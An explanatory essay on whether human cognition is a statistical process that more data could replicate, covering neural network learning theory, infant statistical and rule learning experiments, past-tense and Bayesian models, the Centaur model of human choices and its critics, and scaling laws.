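# Is human cognition a statistical process that more data could replicate?

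## What is claimed when cognition is called statistical

A statistical process, broadly, finds regularities in examples and uses them to predict or choose. Neural networks, the systems behind today's chatbots and image generators, learn this way, and they have become more capable as engineers have given them more data and computing power. Some researchers in cognitive science and artificial intelligence conclude that the human mind works in the same way and that machines will match it with more data and computing power. Others hold that people have something this kind of training cannot supply, such as rules for manipulating symbols, innate structure, or an understanding of causes that comes from acting on the world.

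Long before chatbots, cognitive science began with the view that thinking is computation over symbols, like a program following rules. Its rival, connectionism, models the mind as a network of simple units. *Philosophy of Cognitive Science In the Age of Deep Learning* (Millière, 2024) traces connectionism from 1943, when McCulloch and Pitts proved that networks of idealized neurons can in principle compute any logical function, through Rosenblatt's trainable perceptron of 1958 to the large networks of the last two decades. For much of that time, networks compared badly with symbolic programs. *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022) reports a survey in which 480 language-processing researchers split almost evenly, with 51% agreeing that a model trained only on text, "given enough data and computational resources", could understand language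 in some non-trivial sense. Models have improved enormously since then and opinion has probably moved, but the survey item is still instructive because two people could agree with it and mean quite different things.

### How a neural network learns

A neural network consists of simple units joined by connections, each with a strength called its weight. A unit multiplies each incoming signal by the weight of its connection, adds up the results, and passes on a value that depends on the sum. Training sets the weights by repeating the same steps. The network computes an output from an example input, and a formula called the loss measures how far that output is from the correct one. A procedure called backpropagation then calculates whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, and the training program adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.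 If training goes well, the outputs end up mostly right, though no programmer has written the rule that produces them.

Good results on the training examples are only a means. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, separates two quantities. One is the average loss of a network $f$ on its $n$ training examples:

$$\hat R(f)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(f(x_i),y_i)$$

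The other is the loss to expect on a fresh example from the same source:

$$R(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mu}[\ell(f(x),y)]$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss on a single example and $\mu$ is the probability distribution the examples come from. Nobody knows $\mu$, so researchers estimate $R(f)$ by holding some examples back as a test set. A network that has merely memorized its training examples will have a low loss on them and a high loss on the test set.

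A language model's training examples come from text. The network reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Suppose the text runs "the dog chased the" and continues with "cat". If the network gave "cat" a probability of 0.2, the usual loss is −ln 0.2, or about 1.6. At a probability of 0.5, the loss would be about 0.7. The correct answer is whichever token comes next in the text, so nobody has to label anything, and developers can train on trillions of tokens.

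After a model has learned to predict the next token, developers train it further to follow instructions and to write out its reasoning step by step, as *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) describes. Some of this training is reinforcement learning, in which the model tries an answer, a checker scores it, and the training program adjusts the weights according to the score. An objection to next-token prediction therefore applies to the first stage of a current model's training and may not apply to the later ones.

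### Three senses of "statistical"

In its narrowest sense, "statistical" refers to surface co-occurrence, meaning which words or features appear together. Noam Chomsky challenged this kind of account in 1957 with "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", which is grammatical although hardly anyone had ever put those words side by side. Simple models that predict each word from the few before it cannot distinguish ungrammatical sentences from rare ones. Some neural networks have also relied on surface cues. Mitchell and Krakauer describe how BERT, an early language model, came close to human scores on a test of argument comprehension. Researchers then found that words such as "not" in the answer options helped to predict the right option. When they altered the test to remove these cues, BERT's performance fell to roughly the level of random guessing.

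In the much richer inferential sense, a learner considers structured hypotheses (grammars, causal stories, arrangements of objects in space) and weighs them by probability. Under Bayes' rule, the probability of a hypothesis after the evidence is proportional to its probability beforehand, multiplied by the probability of that evidence if the hypothesis is true. In *Pattern theory*, the mathematician David Mumford gives the example of a man who is hard to make out in a picture. Grouping contours, guessing the likely lighting and applying probable models of clothing may reveal him. The hypotheses can also be entirely symbolic. *One Model for the Learning of Language* (2017) describes a statistical learner that constructs grammars of provably different computational power from surprisingly little data.

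The broad sense covers anything learned by fitting data. Peter Norvig's *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning* uses this sense, defining a statistical model as any mathematical model modified or trained by data points, whether or not it contains probabilities. A straight line fitted to measurements is therefore statistical, and so is a language model, however it works internally.

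Much of the disagreement comes from switching between these senses. In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) describe one example, which they call the "String Statistics Strawman". It argues that language models are statistical models trained on strings of words, that Chomsky showed the surface statistics of strings are not enough to characterize language, and that language models therefore do not model language. The models are statistical in the broad sense, but the conclusion requires them to be statistical in the surface sense. Futrell and Mahowald identify this argument in a commentary by Bolhuis and colleagues, who call the models "useless for linguistics" partly because they are probabilistic. But a probabilistic grammar is also hierarchical, and nobody concludes that children can represent only sounds just because they learn language from sound. This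 rebuttal shows only that a statistical model could learn hierarchical structure. Whether a particular model has done so is an empirical question, as Futrell and Mahowald say.

People who favor statistical accounts also shift between senses of "statistical". Yu, Xu and Liu (2020), in *Statistical patterns of word frequency suggesting the probabilistic nature of human languages*, take regularities in how often words occur to suggest that languages are probabilistic by nature. But a system of strict rules would also produce regular frequencies if its users had some things to say more often than others. The slogan "Scale is all you need", which Mitchell and Krakauer record as a mantra of the field, is plausible largely because of the broad sense. People and networks both count as statistical in that sense because people learn from experience and networks learn from data, but two systems can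 have this in common and very little else.

### Four questions inside one

The claim that more data could replicate human cognition combines four separate questions. Is human thought statistical at some level of description? Could a network carry out the same process? Would training find the weights for that process? Is there enough data of the right kind? These are the questions of description, capacity, training and data.

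The phrase "at some level of description" is usually explained using three levels proposed by David Marr, who studied vision. The computational level describes the problem a system solves and what an ideal solution would look like. The algorithmic level describes the steps and representations the system uses to approximate that solution, and the implementation level describes how physical parts carry out those steps. Griffiths and colleagues give the example of bird flight, which can be explained by the aerodynamics of lift or by feathers, muscles and bones. They warn that Bayes' rule may specify the best solution to a problem, or it may be a hypothesis about the steps people actually go through, and behaviour that fits the rule is consistent with both. They propose that symbolic systems describe the problems human minds solve, while something closer to a neural network solves them. On that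 view, "thought is symbolic" and "thought is statistical" can both be true, at different levels.

Addition shows how different the questions are. It follows a rule, so 7 + 5 is 12 regardless of how often the sum comes up, yet neural networks can learn it from examples. In *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, Quirke and Barez (2024) trained a one-layer transformer (the network design behind language models) to add whole numbers and then analyzed its method. The network had split the task into parallel streams, one for each digit, and used different procedures for different digit positions. Its loss was high on a rare type of sum.

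Dimitris Papailiopoulos maintains a public ranking of the smallest transformers that can add ten-digit numbers. It began when he asked two AI coding agents to train the smallest network that would reach 99% accuracy, and their networks had 6,080 and 1,644 weights. There are about 10²⁰ pairs of ten-digit numbers, so networks this small cannot be storing a table of answers. The ranking has a separate category for networks whose weights a person set by hand. Those entries show only that the design can represent addition, whether or not training could find weights that work.

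The reverse case is also possible. A baker who judges dough by touch has learned from thousands of loaves, and her skill may well be statistical in every sense. A modest network could perhaps represent the relation between the feel of the dough and the quality of the bread, and perhaps learn it through training. But nobody recorded the pressure on her fingertips, so even if the answers to the first three questions were all yes, the project would still fail for lack of data.

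Critics and enthusiasts often think they disagree when they are answering different questions. In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) argue that human-level machine intelligence is impossible, but they grant that network capacity is not the bottleneck. Their case rests largely on the claim that human behaviour comes from a process with no stable distribution, so no sample of data from it could be adequate. A proof that networks can represent anything does not affect that argument.

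### What a network can represent and what training finds

Such a proof exists, within limits. It is the universal approximation theorem, which Cybenko and others established in 1989. In Zhao's statement, take a network with one layer of $m$ hidden units between input and output,

$$h(x)=c_1\,\sigma(u_1\cdot x+t_1)+\dots+c_m\,\sigma(u_m\cdot x+t_m)$$

where every $u_k$, $t_k$ and $c_k$ is adjustable (each $u_k$ holds one weight per input variable) and $\sigma$ is the function each unit applies to its sum. If $\sigma$ is continuous and not a polynomial, then for every continuous function $g$ on a closed and bounded region, and every tolerance $\varepsilon > 0$, some network of this form stays within $\varepsilon$ of $g$ everywhere in the region.

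The idea is simple in one dimension. Each unit acts as a switch that turns on when the input passes a certain point. A sum of switches makes a staircase, which can follow any continuous curve if its steps are narrow enough. About 200 steps are enough to stay within 0.01 of a curve whose slope never exceeds 2. With ten input variables, the same method requires 200¹⁰ cells, or about 10²³. Zhao points out that functions with suitable structure avoid this growth, so the size of the network needed depends heavily on what it has to represent.

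The theorem guarantees that good weights exist, but not that training on a finite set of examples will find them. Landgrebe and Smith add that it presupposes a fixed function to approximate, and they deny that there is one for human behaviour. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) separate capacity from data by fitting the curve $x^2$ with networks of twelve hidden units, which allow at most twelve bends in an otherwise straight line. As the training points increased from 5 to 150, the number of bends in use rose only from ten to twelve, but the error fell from 0.399 to 0.052, mostly because the bends were better placed.

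The theorem also covers only a bounded region, and a network fitted inside that region may do anything outside it. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) studied networks built from the common ReLU unit, which outputs zero for a negative sum and the sum itself for a positive one. Beyond the training range, the networks' outputs almost immediately followed straight lines. The networks failed to extend squares, cosines and square roots, but did extend linear functions when the training examples covered all directions. The proof assumes an infinitely wide network trained in infinitely small steps, though experiments with ordinary networks of various depths and widths gave similar results. These were simple feedforward networks, and the result does not automatically transfer to language models. It does show that a good fit within the training data does not by itself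 ensure a good fit beyond it.

### Inductive bias

Those straight lines are an instance of inductive bias, which is whatever makes a learner prefer one generalization over others that fit the same examples. In a small case from Griffiths and colleagues, two learners are told that the string "1,2 -> 3" is valid and must say what other strings might be. One proposes "3,4 -> 5" because it takes the example to be about the number line. The other proposes "3,4 -> 3" because it assumes that strings sharing characters with the example are more likely to be valid. Both fit the data perfectly. More examples would narrow the choice, but no finite number would leave only one possible rule, so every learner needs some preference of its own.

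How much data a learner needs depends on how well that preference suits the task. *What they do when in doubt* (2020) reports that LSTMs, an older type of network that reads a sequence item by item, learned to count, add and multiply by a constant from a single training example per task. People are therefore not the only learners that can learn a lot from little data.

A bias also doesn't have to be innate. Some bias comes from the design of the network. Millière mentions vision networks, whose filters detect the same feature wherever it appears in an image. Some comes from the training objective. Futrell and Mahowald cite work in which networks learned to turn statements into questions by a rule based on word order, and later work in which a different objective, on the same data, led to the rule based on sentence structure. Earlier learning can also supply a bias, so a network already trained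 on a lot of text has different biases on a new task than an untrained one. Evidence that networks lack the right inductive bias is therefore not yet evidence that people are born with something networks lack.

### Three meanings of "more data"

The formula for expected loss helps clarify what "more data" might mean. Adding more of the same text increases the number of examples, $n$, without changing their source, $\mu$. The best-known scaling laws describe this kind of growth. They are fitted formulas that give loss as a function of model size, data or computing power.

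New kinds of data change $\mu$. Griffiths and colleagues mention networks trained on first-person video, meant to approximate what a child takes in, and note that these models did not yet have strong symbolic abilities. Such data may contain regularities that no amount of text would reveal.

When a system generates data by trying things, $\mu$ depends on what the system does. A model that attempts a proof and receives a verdict from a checker has produced a new example, and its next attempts will come from a slightly different distribution. This source of data can keep growing when text is scarce, but it is limited by the supply of trustworthy verdicts. These are easy to get for addition and computer code, and harder to get for bread, because somebody has to bake the loaf.

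## Statistics and rules in human learning and choice

Some of the best-known evidence on whether human thought is statistical at some level of description comes from babies.

### Syllables that go together

Speech has no reliable gaps between words. A baby who hears "prettybaby" has to work out somehow that "pretty" is a unit and "tyba" is not. One available clue is the transitional probability, meaning how often one syllable follows another:

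$$P(Y\mid X)=\frac{\text{frequency of } XY}{\text{frequency of } X}$$

Saffran, Aslin and Newport (1996), in *Statistical learning by 8-month-old infants*, tested whether infants use transitional probability, the probability that one syllable follows another, to find words in speech. A speech synthesizer produced two minutes of syllables in a flat voice, without pauses or stress (*bidakupadotigolabubidaku*...). The stream consisted of four made-up words (*bidaku*, *padoti*, *golabu* and *tupiro*), each of which occurred 45 times, in random order but never twice in a row. "Da" followed "bi" all 45 times, so the transitional probability was 45/45, or 1.0. "Ku" ends a word, and any of the three other words could come next, so "pa" followed it about 15 times out of 45, a probability of about 0.33. Only these drops in probability showed where one word ended and another began.

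The researchers then played short strings and timed how long each infant kept looking at a blinking light while a string played. Infants who know something well tend to attend longer to something new. The 24 infants listened for 7.97 seconds on average to the made-up words and for 8.85 seconds to the same syllables in orders they had never heard. Another 24 infants took a harder test, which compared words with "part-words" that straddled a boundary between two words. They listened for 6.77 seconds to words and 7.60 to part-words.

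These differences are under a second, and the harder test had a flaw. Each word occurred 45 times and each part-word only about 15, so an infant could have kept a rough count of whole strings without tracking which syllable predicts which. In 1998 the same researchers matched the frequencies, and the effect remained. Aslin (2017), in *Statistical learning*, counts dozens of confirmations across senses, kinds of material and species. Infants do seem to pick up statistics from exposure alone, but if other animals do too, this ability cannot by itself explain why only humans learn language. The original experimenters suggested only that some of early development might rest on innately biased statistical learning.

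### Rules over new syllables

In 1999 Gary Marcus and three colleagues tried to show that infants also learn abstract rules. Seven-month-olds heard two minutes of three-syllable strings in one pattern, either ABA ("ga ti ga") or ABB ("ga ti ti"). They were then tested on strings made only of new syllables, such as "wo fe wo" and "wo fe fe". Fifteen of 16 infants attended longer to the new pattern, and the average difference was about 40%. Two further experiments, with 16 infants each, addressed simpler explanations. In one, the researchers chose the consonants so that infants could not succeed by following a sequence of sound features. In the other, they compared ABB with AAB, which both contain an immediate repetition, so infants could not tell them apart just by noticing one.

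Transitional probabilities between syllables are useless here, because "fe" had never followed "wo" in training. Marcus and his colleagues concluded that infants have one learning tool that tracks statistics and another that handles variables, which lets them learn "the third item is the same as the first" whatever the items are.

They also trained a simple recurrent network to predict the next syllable. This kind of network reads a sequence step by step and keeps a copy of its previous internal state. It failed on the new syllables. According to *Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap* (2021), it failed because backpropagation never updated the weights for syllables absent from training.

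*Which Learning Algorithms Can Generalize Identity-Based Rules to Novel Inputs?* (2016) proves this for a wide class of learners, including feedforward networks with any number of hidden layers. Suppose the valid two-letter words are AA, BB, CC and so on, and the letters Y and Z never occur in training. If the labels Y and Z are swapped only in second position, the training examples stay the same, but the new word YY becomes YZ. A learner whose results do not depend on such relabelling must rate YY and YZ alike, so it cannot have learned that the two letters must match. The gap is qualitative for these learners, because no number of further examples made from the old letters would remove it.

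Some networks fall outside the proof's assumptions. *Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap* tests convolutional networks, which reuse one set of weights across many inputs, on the ABA and ABB task. These networks extended the patterns to unseen words. They needed a different inductive bias, which came from their design.

Other modellers had replied to Marcus much earlier. *A review of computational models of basic rule learning* (Alhama and Zuidema, 2019) covers ten networks that researchers built in response. Mark Seidenberg and Jeffrey Elman pointed out that infants had heard months of speech before the experiment, whereas Marcus's network started from nothing. They first trained a network on 120 syllables to indicate whether each syllable matched the one before, and then trained it to tell ABA from ABB. New ABA strings produced outputs close to 0, and new ABB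 strings produced 0.62 and 0.85. But this network received examples of both patterns along with the correct answers, while each infant heard only one pattern and received no correction. Marcus added that the training signal was itself a rule, "if X equals Y, output 1". Seidenberg and Elman answered that the signal came from outside the network and did not put a rule inside it. They seem to be right, but it is unclear where an infant would get such a signal.

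Gerry Altmann and Zoltán Dienes froze some of their network's weights during the test, so that it kept part of what it had learned, and let the other weights keep changing. Its predictions were closer to strings in the familiar pattern. Marcus objected that this result depended on the measure, and that the network wavered between the two patterns when judged by its most active output unit. Several other modellers built in a component that detects repeated syllables. Peter Dominey and Franck Ramus's network failed without one and succeeded after they added a short-term memory that compares each syllable with the last five. Such networks do the task, but their designers built in much of what Marcus said was missing.

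Alhama and Zuidema concluded in 2019 that nobody had settled the dispute. They also found the rule account incomplete, because "X equals Z" describes what an infant has learned but not how the infant learned it from 16 strings.

### Do infants learn the rule at all?

Both sides of this argument took the infant result for granted, but it now looks doubtful. *The profile of abstract rule learning in infancy* (Rabagliati, Ferguson and Lew‐Williams, 2018) pooled 63 experiments with 1,318 infants and found an average effect of about 0.25 standard deviations, compared with 0.76 to 1.19 in the three original experiments. It also found signs that failed studies had gone unpublished. *Robustness of the rule‐learning effect in 7‐month‐old infants* (Geambașu, Spit and colleagues, 2022) repeated the ABA and ABB experiment with the original recordings and 96 infants in four Dutch laboratories, and found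 that the infants looked equally long whichever kind of string they heard.

In September 2026, Visser, Geambasu and colleagues published *ManyBabies 3*, a much larger study. They fixed their method and analysis in advance, made new syllables suited to many languages, and analyzed data from 650 infants aged 5 to 12 months from 30 laboratories. They found no effect of the pattern. Age, exposure to several languages and how attention was measured made no difference either. Only one of the 31 samples, with 15 infants, showed a significant effect.

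Visser and colleagues report a Bayes factor of about 30 in favour of no effect, meaning that their data are about 30 times as probable if there is no effect as if there is one. That figure depends on how large an effect the alternative hypothesis allows, and they allowed for a very wide range, which favours the null result. Their estimate of the effect is more persuasive, with a 95% interval that runs from looking times about 3% shorter for familiar patterns to about 2% longer, so an effect close to the original 40% is unlikely. The infants were not simply ignoring the procedure, since their looking times fell steadily over the twelve trials, from more than seven seconds to about five.

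These results don't prove that infants cannot learn rules, because looking time is an indirect measure and two minutes of syllables is a short lesson. Adults certainly can learn them, and can easily tell that "zu mip zu" follows the ABA pattern and "zu mip mip" does not. But the popular argument that the ability must be innate because babies extract such rules within minutes at seven months no longer has support. The ability may still be innate, or it may develop later from much more experience.

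### The past tense

Older children make mistakes that nobody taught them. Many English-speaking children say "went", later say "goed", and eventually go back to "went". The usual explanation was that they had discovered the rule "add -ed" and were applying it too widely. In 1986 David Rumelhart and James McClelland showed that a network could make similar mistakes without containing any such rule. The network took the sound of a verb stem and produced the sound of its past tense. They trained it on ten common verbs, most of them irregular, and then on 420 verbs. It learned the irregular forms, began to regularize some of them, and slowly returned to the correct forms.

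In 1988, Steven Pinker and Alan Prince published a long critique of Rumelhart and McClelland's network, and Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued more broadly that networks cannot combine known parts systematically. Pinker and Prince observed that the mistakes appeared just when Rumelhart and McClelland added hundreds of mostly regular verbs all at once, which corresponds to nothing in a child's experience. Some outputs were bizarre, such as "membled" as the past tense of "mail". And because the network received only sounds, it had to treat "ring" and "wring" alike, although one becomes "rang" and the other "wrung". Pinker later defended an account in which people memorize irregular forms and apply a rule to every verb for which they remember no irregular form.

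Several of these faults were specific to that network. In 2018 Christo Kirov and Ryan Cotterell trained a newer kind, which reads a verb's stem one sound at a time and then produces the past tense the same way. It learned nearly all its training verbs and inflected almost all new regular verbs correctly. "Ring" and "wring" also pose little problem for a language model, because it can use the rest of the sentence to tell them apart.

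But made-up verbs are a harder test, because people's answers vary. Some give the past tense of "spling" as "splinged", others as "splang" or "splung". When Maria Corkery and colleagues tested Kirov and Cotterell's design on such verbs in 2019, copies that had started from different random weights varied a good deal in how well they matched people. Even their pooled results matched people's answers less closely than those of an older rule-based model. Networks can learn the English past tense, and Pinker and Prince's best examples no longer count against them, but the evidence that they learn it the way people do is weaker.

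### Bayesian minds

Bayesian models of cognition combine statistics and rules, which researchers in the debates over infants and verbs treat as rival explanations. In these models, a learner weighs hypotheses by their probability, and some of those hypotheses may be rules.

The ABA pattern makes a convenient example. Suppose a language has eight syllables and a listener considers two hypotheses. If any three syllables can form a string, there are 8³, or 512, possible strings. If the third syllable has to repeat the first, there are only 8², or 64. The listener starts by giving the repetition rule a 1% chance and then hears "ga ti ga". That string has a probability of 1/64 under the rule and 1/512 without it, so Bayes' rule gives

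$$P(\text{rule}\mid\text{"ga ti ga"})=\frac{0.01\times\frac{1}{64}}{0.01\times\frac{1}{64}+0.99\times\frac{1}{512}}\approx 0.075$$

One string raises the probability of the rule from 1% to about 7%, a second string that fits raises it to 39%, and a third to 84%. The rule becomes more probable even though nobody has stated it or given an example of a wrong string, because if any string were allowed, it would be an odd coincidence for the first and last syllables to keep matching. This is how Bayesian models explain how people learn a lot from a few examples. Michael Frank and Joshua Tenenbaum built one for Marcus's task, and Alhama and Zuidema value it because it addresses why a learner should prefer one rule among the many that fit, which most of the networks did not.

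A computer program could do this calculation by storing the two hypotheses as symbols and multiplying, but a network could arrive at the same numbers without storing either hypothesis. Suppose the network is trained on many short samples from invented languages, one in a hundred of which follows the repetition rule. After two strings that fit the rule and then the syllables "li da", the Bayesian listener expects "li" with a probability of 0.39 + 0.61/8, or about 0.47. The usual loss for predicting the next token is lowest, on average, when the network's outputs equal the true conditional probabilities, so a perfectly trained network would also output 0.47. An experimenter who saw only the answers could not tell it from the program, though the two might well differ on a ninth syllable that the network had never encountered. The claim that the mind is Bayesian is therefore compatible with both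 a symbolic account and a network account. In Marr's terms, it describes the problem and its ideal solution but does not specify the steps the mind uses.

Critics have also long complained that Bayesian models are too flexible. If the listener had given the rule a starting probability of 50% instead of 1%, the same two strings would have raised it to 98% rather than 39%. A researcher who can choose the starting probabilities after seeing the data could fit a quick learner or a slow one. The models are more convincing when researchers measure those probabilities separately, or use the same ones for several tasks.

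### Predictive processing

Predictive processing is a proposal about how the brain might carry out something like this. On this view, higher levels of the brain constantly predict the signals coming from lower levels. The lower levels pass up mainly the mismatch, called the prediction error, and the brain revises its guess to reduce it. For a single quantity with normally distributed uncertainty, the revision is

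$$\text{new guess}=\text{old guess}+K\,(\text{observation}-\text{old guess}),\qquad K=\frac{\sigma_{g}^2}{\sigma_{g}^2+\sigma_{o}^2}$$

where $\sigma_g$ is the uncertainty of the guess and $\sigma_o$ that of the observation. Say someone picks up a mug that she expects to weigh 300 grams, give or take 40, and it feels like 400 grams, give or take 80. Then K is 1,600/8,000, or 0.2, and her new estimate is 320 grams. Bayes' rule gives exactly the same answer, which is why many researchers hold the two theories together.

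There is good evidence that the brain responds to violated expectations. In 1980 Marta Kutas and Steven Hillyard recorded people's brain activity as they read sentences such as "He spread the warm bread with socks", and the unexpected last word produced a distinctive electrical response. This shows that expectations affect the response, but not that the brain only predicts, since someone who knows a rule will have expectations too.

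Predictive processing resembles language models in that both involve reducing prediction error, but the resemblance is limited. According to the theory, an error in the brain changes the current guess within a fraction of a second and also changes neural connections over time. In a standard language model, errors adjust the weights during training, and the weights then stay fixed while people use it. In some versions of predictive processing, people also reduce errors by acting, for instance by turning a mug round to look for a handle.

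### Centaur

Bayesian models usually cover one kind of task each. Centaur is the most direct attempt so far to build a general model of human behaviour from data. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) introduced it in a preprint, *Centaur*, and *Nature* published the work in July 2025. They started with Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B and trained it further on Psych-101, a collection of 160 psychology experiments written out in words, with 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people. The training counted only errors in predicting people's responses, so Centaur learned to predict choices and not the experimenters' instructions. It added weights equal to only 0.15% of Llama's own. Centaur therefore depends heavily on what Llama had already learned from text, which contained far more language than any child hears.

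For the main test, Binz and colleagues set aside a tenth of the participants. They then tried experiments not in Psych-101. The table gives the average loss per response, so lower is better.

| Test | Centaur | Llama without the added training | Specialized cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task, new cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
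| Familiar task, changed to three options | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

A loss of 0.44 means that Centaur typically assigned about 64% probability to the choice a person actually made, since $e^{-0.44}\approx 0.64$. The specialized models, which psychologists had designed for particular tasks, assigned about 57%. Centaur outperformed them in all but one experiment. That is impressive for a single model, though it still left a good part of people's behavior unpredicted.

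The tests on altered experiments vary in strength. The new cover story replaced spaceships with magic carpets but kept the structure of the task. In the three-option task, people repeatedly chose among three sources of reward. Psych-101 had experiments with two such options and with more than three, but none with exactly three, so Centaur did not have to go far beyond its training. Its rival did badly there, with a loss of 0.98, not much better than the 1.10 from guessing evenly among three options. Logical reasoning was a bigger step, because Binz and colleagues had kept all such studies out of Psych-101. The typical probability rose from about 15% for Llama to about 19% for Centaur, with no specialized model for comparison.

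In all these tests, Centaur had access to the person's earlier choices. Binz and colleagues also ran a harder test in which Centaur acted as the participant and saw only its own earlier choices. On three tasks it produced patterns much like those of people, including differences between simulated individuals. A model of people should also share their weaknesses, and Centaur did so in a game that involved predicting an opponent. It was right 64% of the time about human opponents and 35% of the time about artificial ones, much as the original participants had been.

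### What was Centaur using?

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, suspected that Centaur was exploiting patterns in the answers and relying little on the tasks. They altered the text of the four tasks on which it predicted people best in three ways: removing the instructions, removing everything except the choices themselves, and replacing the instructions with an order to output the letter J every time. (Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* gives this order as "Please choose option A", which is not the paper's wording.) They argued that a model that understood the altered text should do no better than chance in the first two conditions and answer J throughout the third.

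Centaur did neither. Without instructions, or with the misleading ones, it still beat the specialized models on all four tasks. Given only the sequence of choices, it beat them on two. In Live Science, Ding compared Centaur to a student who has learned tricks for guessing exam answers.

It is easy to see how a bare sequence of choices can be so informative. Take someone who repeats her previous choice 80% of the time in a task with two options. A predictor that knows this about her, and knows nothing about the task, has an average loss of

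$$-(0.8\ln 0.8+0.2\ln 0.2)\approx 0.50$$

which is well below the 0.69 for guessing evenly. It is even below the specialized models' average of 0.56, although that average covers many different tasks. Habits of this sort are a genuine fact about people. But a model that had learned only such habits would have learned rather little about how people think.

The misleading instruction is less damaging than it sounds. Centaur had to predict a person's choices, and the transcript still included that person's earlier choices, most of which presumably ignored the order to press J. A psychologist who understood the order perfectly would soon notice this and predict that the participant would keep ignoring it. Removing the instructions also left much of the task information in place. In a task about planting trees, for example, the remaining text still described each tree and stated how many points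 the participant won or could have won. The stronger evidence comes from the sequences stripped of all words, where Centaur lost its advantage on half the tasks.

Liu and Ding also found that, on every task, Centaur did significantly better with the original text than with any of the altered versions, so it was using the wording in some way. They acknowledge that this may be because the original text resembled its training material, and they do not reject the general approach. Centaur probably combines real information about the tasks with shortcuts, in proportions nobody has established. The earlier tests on altered experiments are evidence against pure memorization, but they do not rule out shortcuts that also work in similar experiments.

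In *Can Large Language Models Simulate Human Cognition Beyond Behavioral Imitation?*, Gu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to make such shortcuts harder. They asked language models to reason about a research problem as a particular AI researcher would. Llama 3.1 scored 3.02 out of 5 for sharing the researcher's basic assumptions when given the researcher's earlier work on other topics, and 3.03 when given nothing. The researcher's work on the same topic raised the score to 3.55. That looks more like borrowing from closely related papers than learning how the researcher thinks. However, another language model gave the scores, and the introductions of published papers are a polished record of anyone's thinking.

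### From matching behaviour to matching mechanism

Even if Centaur's critics are wrong and it uses no shortcuts, that wouldn't show that it works as people do. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) criticizes the preprint for treating the replication of behaviour as a sign that Centaur and the human mind share underlying mechanisms. The objection is logically sound. Quirke and Barez had to look inside their small network to find out how it added, because many other methods would have produced the same correct sums.

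Binz and colleagues also examined response times. They found that people took longer over responses when Centaur was more uncertain about them, and that Centaur's uncertainty accounted for response times better than the other models' uncertainty did. But people take longer over harder decisions, so any model that accurately predicts which decisions are hard should do well on this test.

They also compared Centaur with brain scans. In one study, 94 people had each made 300 choices in a scanner. The researchers recorded Centaur's internal activity as it processed the same choices, then used regression to predict the activity in each region of a person's brain from it. Centaur's activity gave better predictions than Llama's, and both did much better than a traditional cognitive model. Since Centaur had not been trained on brain data, training on choices must have brought its internal activity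 closer to something in the brain. A second comparison used scans of five people who had each read 1,000 six-word sentences, and focused on the brain's language areas.

Such results show that a model's internal activity contains information that is also present in the brain, but not that the two use it in the same way. A regression can pick out whatever helps from thousands of the model's internal values, while a traditional model gives it only a handful of variables. The shared information may also be ordinary. In a game of repeated choices, brain activity will vary with whether the person has just won, and the internal activity of a model given the text "you won" will carry that information too.

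Behaviour can sometimes show which mechanism is at work, if different mechanisms would lead to different choices in the experiment. In the spaceship task used in those brain scans, each of two ships usually flies to its own planet but occasionally goes to the other one. Suppose a player takes the first ship, lands on the unusual planet and finds treasure. A player who repeats whatever led to treasure will take the first ship again, while one who plans will switch to the second, because it is more likely to return to that planet. People show both patterns and mixtures of them, and so did Centaur when it played the task itself. Switching is good evidence that a person is planning, because it is hard to see why else they would do it. But Centaur was trained on thousands of records of people who switched, so it could have learned the pattern from them without planning.

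## How performance grows with data, and how much data there is

After training on ten million human choices, Centaur predicted people better than Llama did. Advocates of scale argue that gains like this are general, so a network given more examples and more computing power will keep getting better at whatever the examples contain.

### The bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Richard Sutton (2019) drew on seventy years of AI research to argue that general methods that exploit computing power eventually beat methods built on human knowledge. The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on searching enormous numbers of moves, to the dismay of researchers who had been trying to program an understanding of the game. The same happened in Go about twenty years later, once programs combined search with learning from games against themselves. In speech recognition,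 statistical methods overtook programs that contained knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed features.

Sutton's explanation is largely that computing power keeps getting cheaper. Built-in knowledge brings quick gains that later level off, while search and learning keep improving as computing power grows.

Sutton picked his own cases, but four fields are good evidence for his lesson. The lesson is about computing power, though, not data. The chess program owed little to learning from examples, and the Go programs generated their own. Human writing does not get cheaper every year as chips do. The lesson also doesn't imply that successful machines think as people do. The chess researchers correctly objected that people don't play by brute-force search, but the program still won. Sutton's examples also keep some built-in structure.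 He notes that vision networks still use convolution, an inductive bias.

### Scaling laws

A year later, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured how much scale helps. They trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion weights on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens, taken from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. When data were the only thing in short supply, the loss on unseen text closely followed the curve

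$$L(D)=\left(\frac{D_c}{D}\right)^{0.095}$$

where $D$ is the number of training tokens and $D_c$ is a constant. Doubling $D$ multiplies the loss by $2^{-0.095}$, or about 0.94. Each doubling therefore cuts the loss by about 6%, whether it takes the data from one billion tokens to two or from ten billion to twenty. A curve of this kind is called a power law. Kaplan and colleagues found similar ones for the size of the model and for computing power. The shape of the network mattered far less, and a few wide layers did almost as well as many narrow ones. They saw no sign of the curves levelling off, although they pointed out that this must happen eventually, because loss cannot fall below zero.

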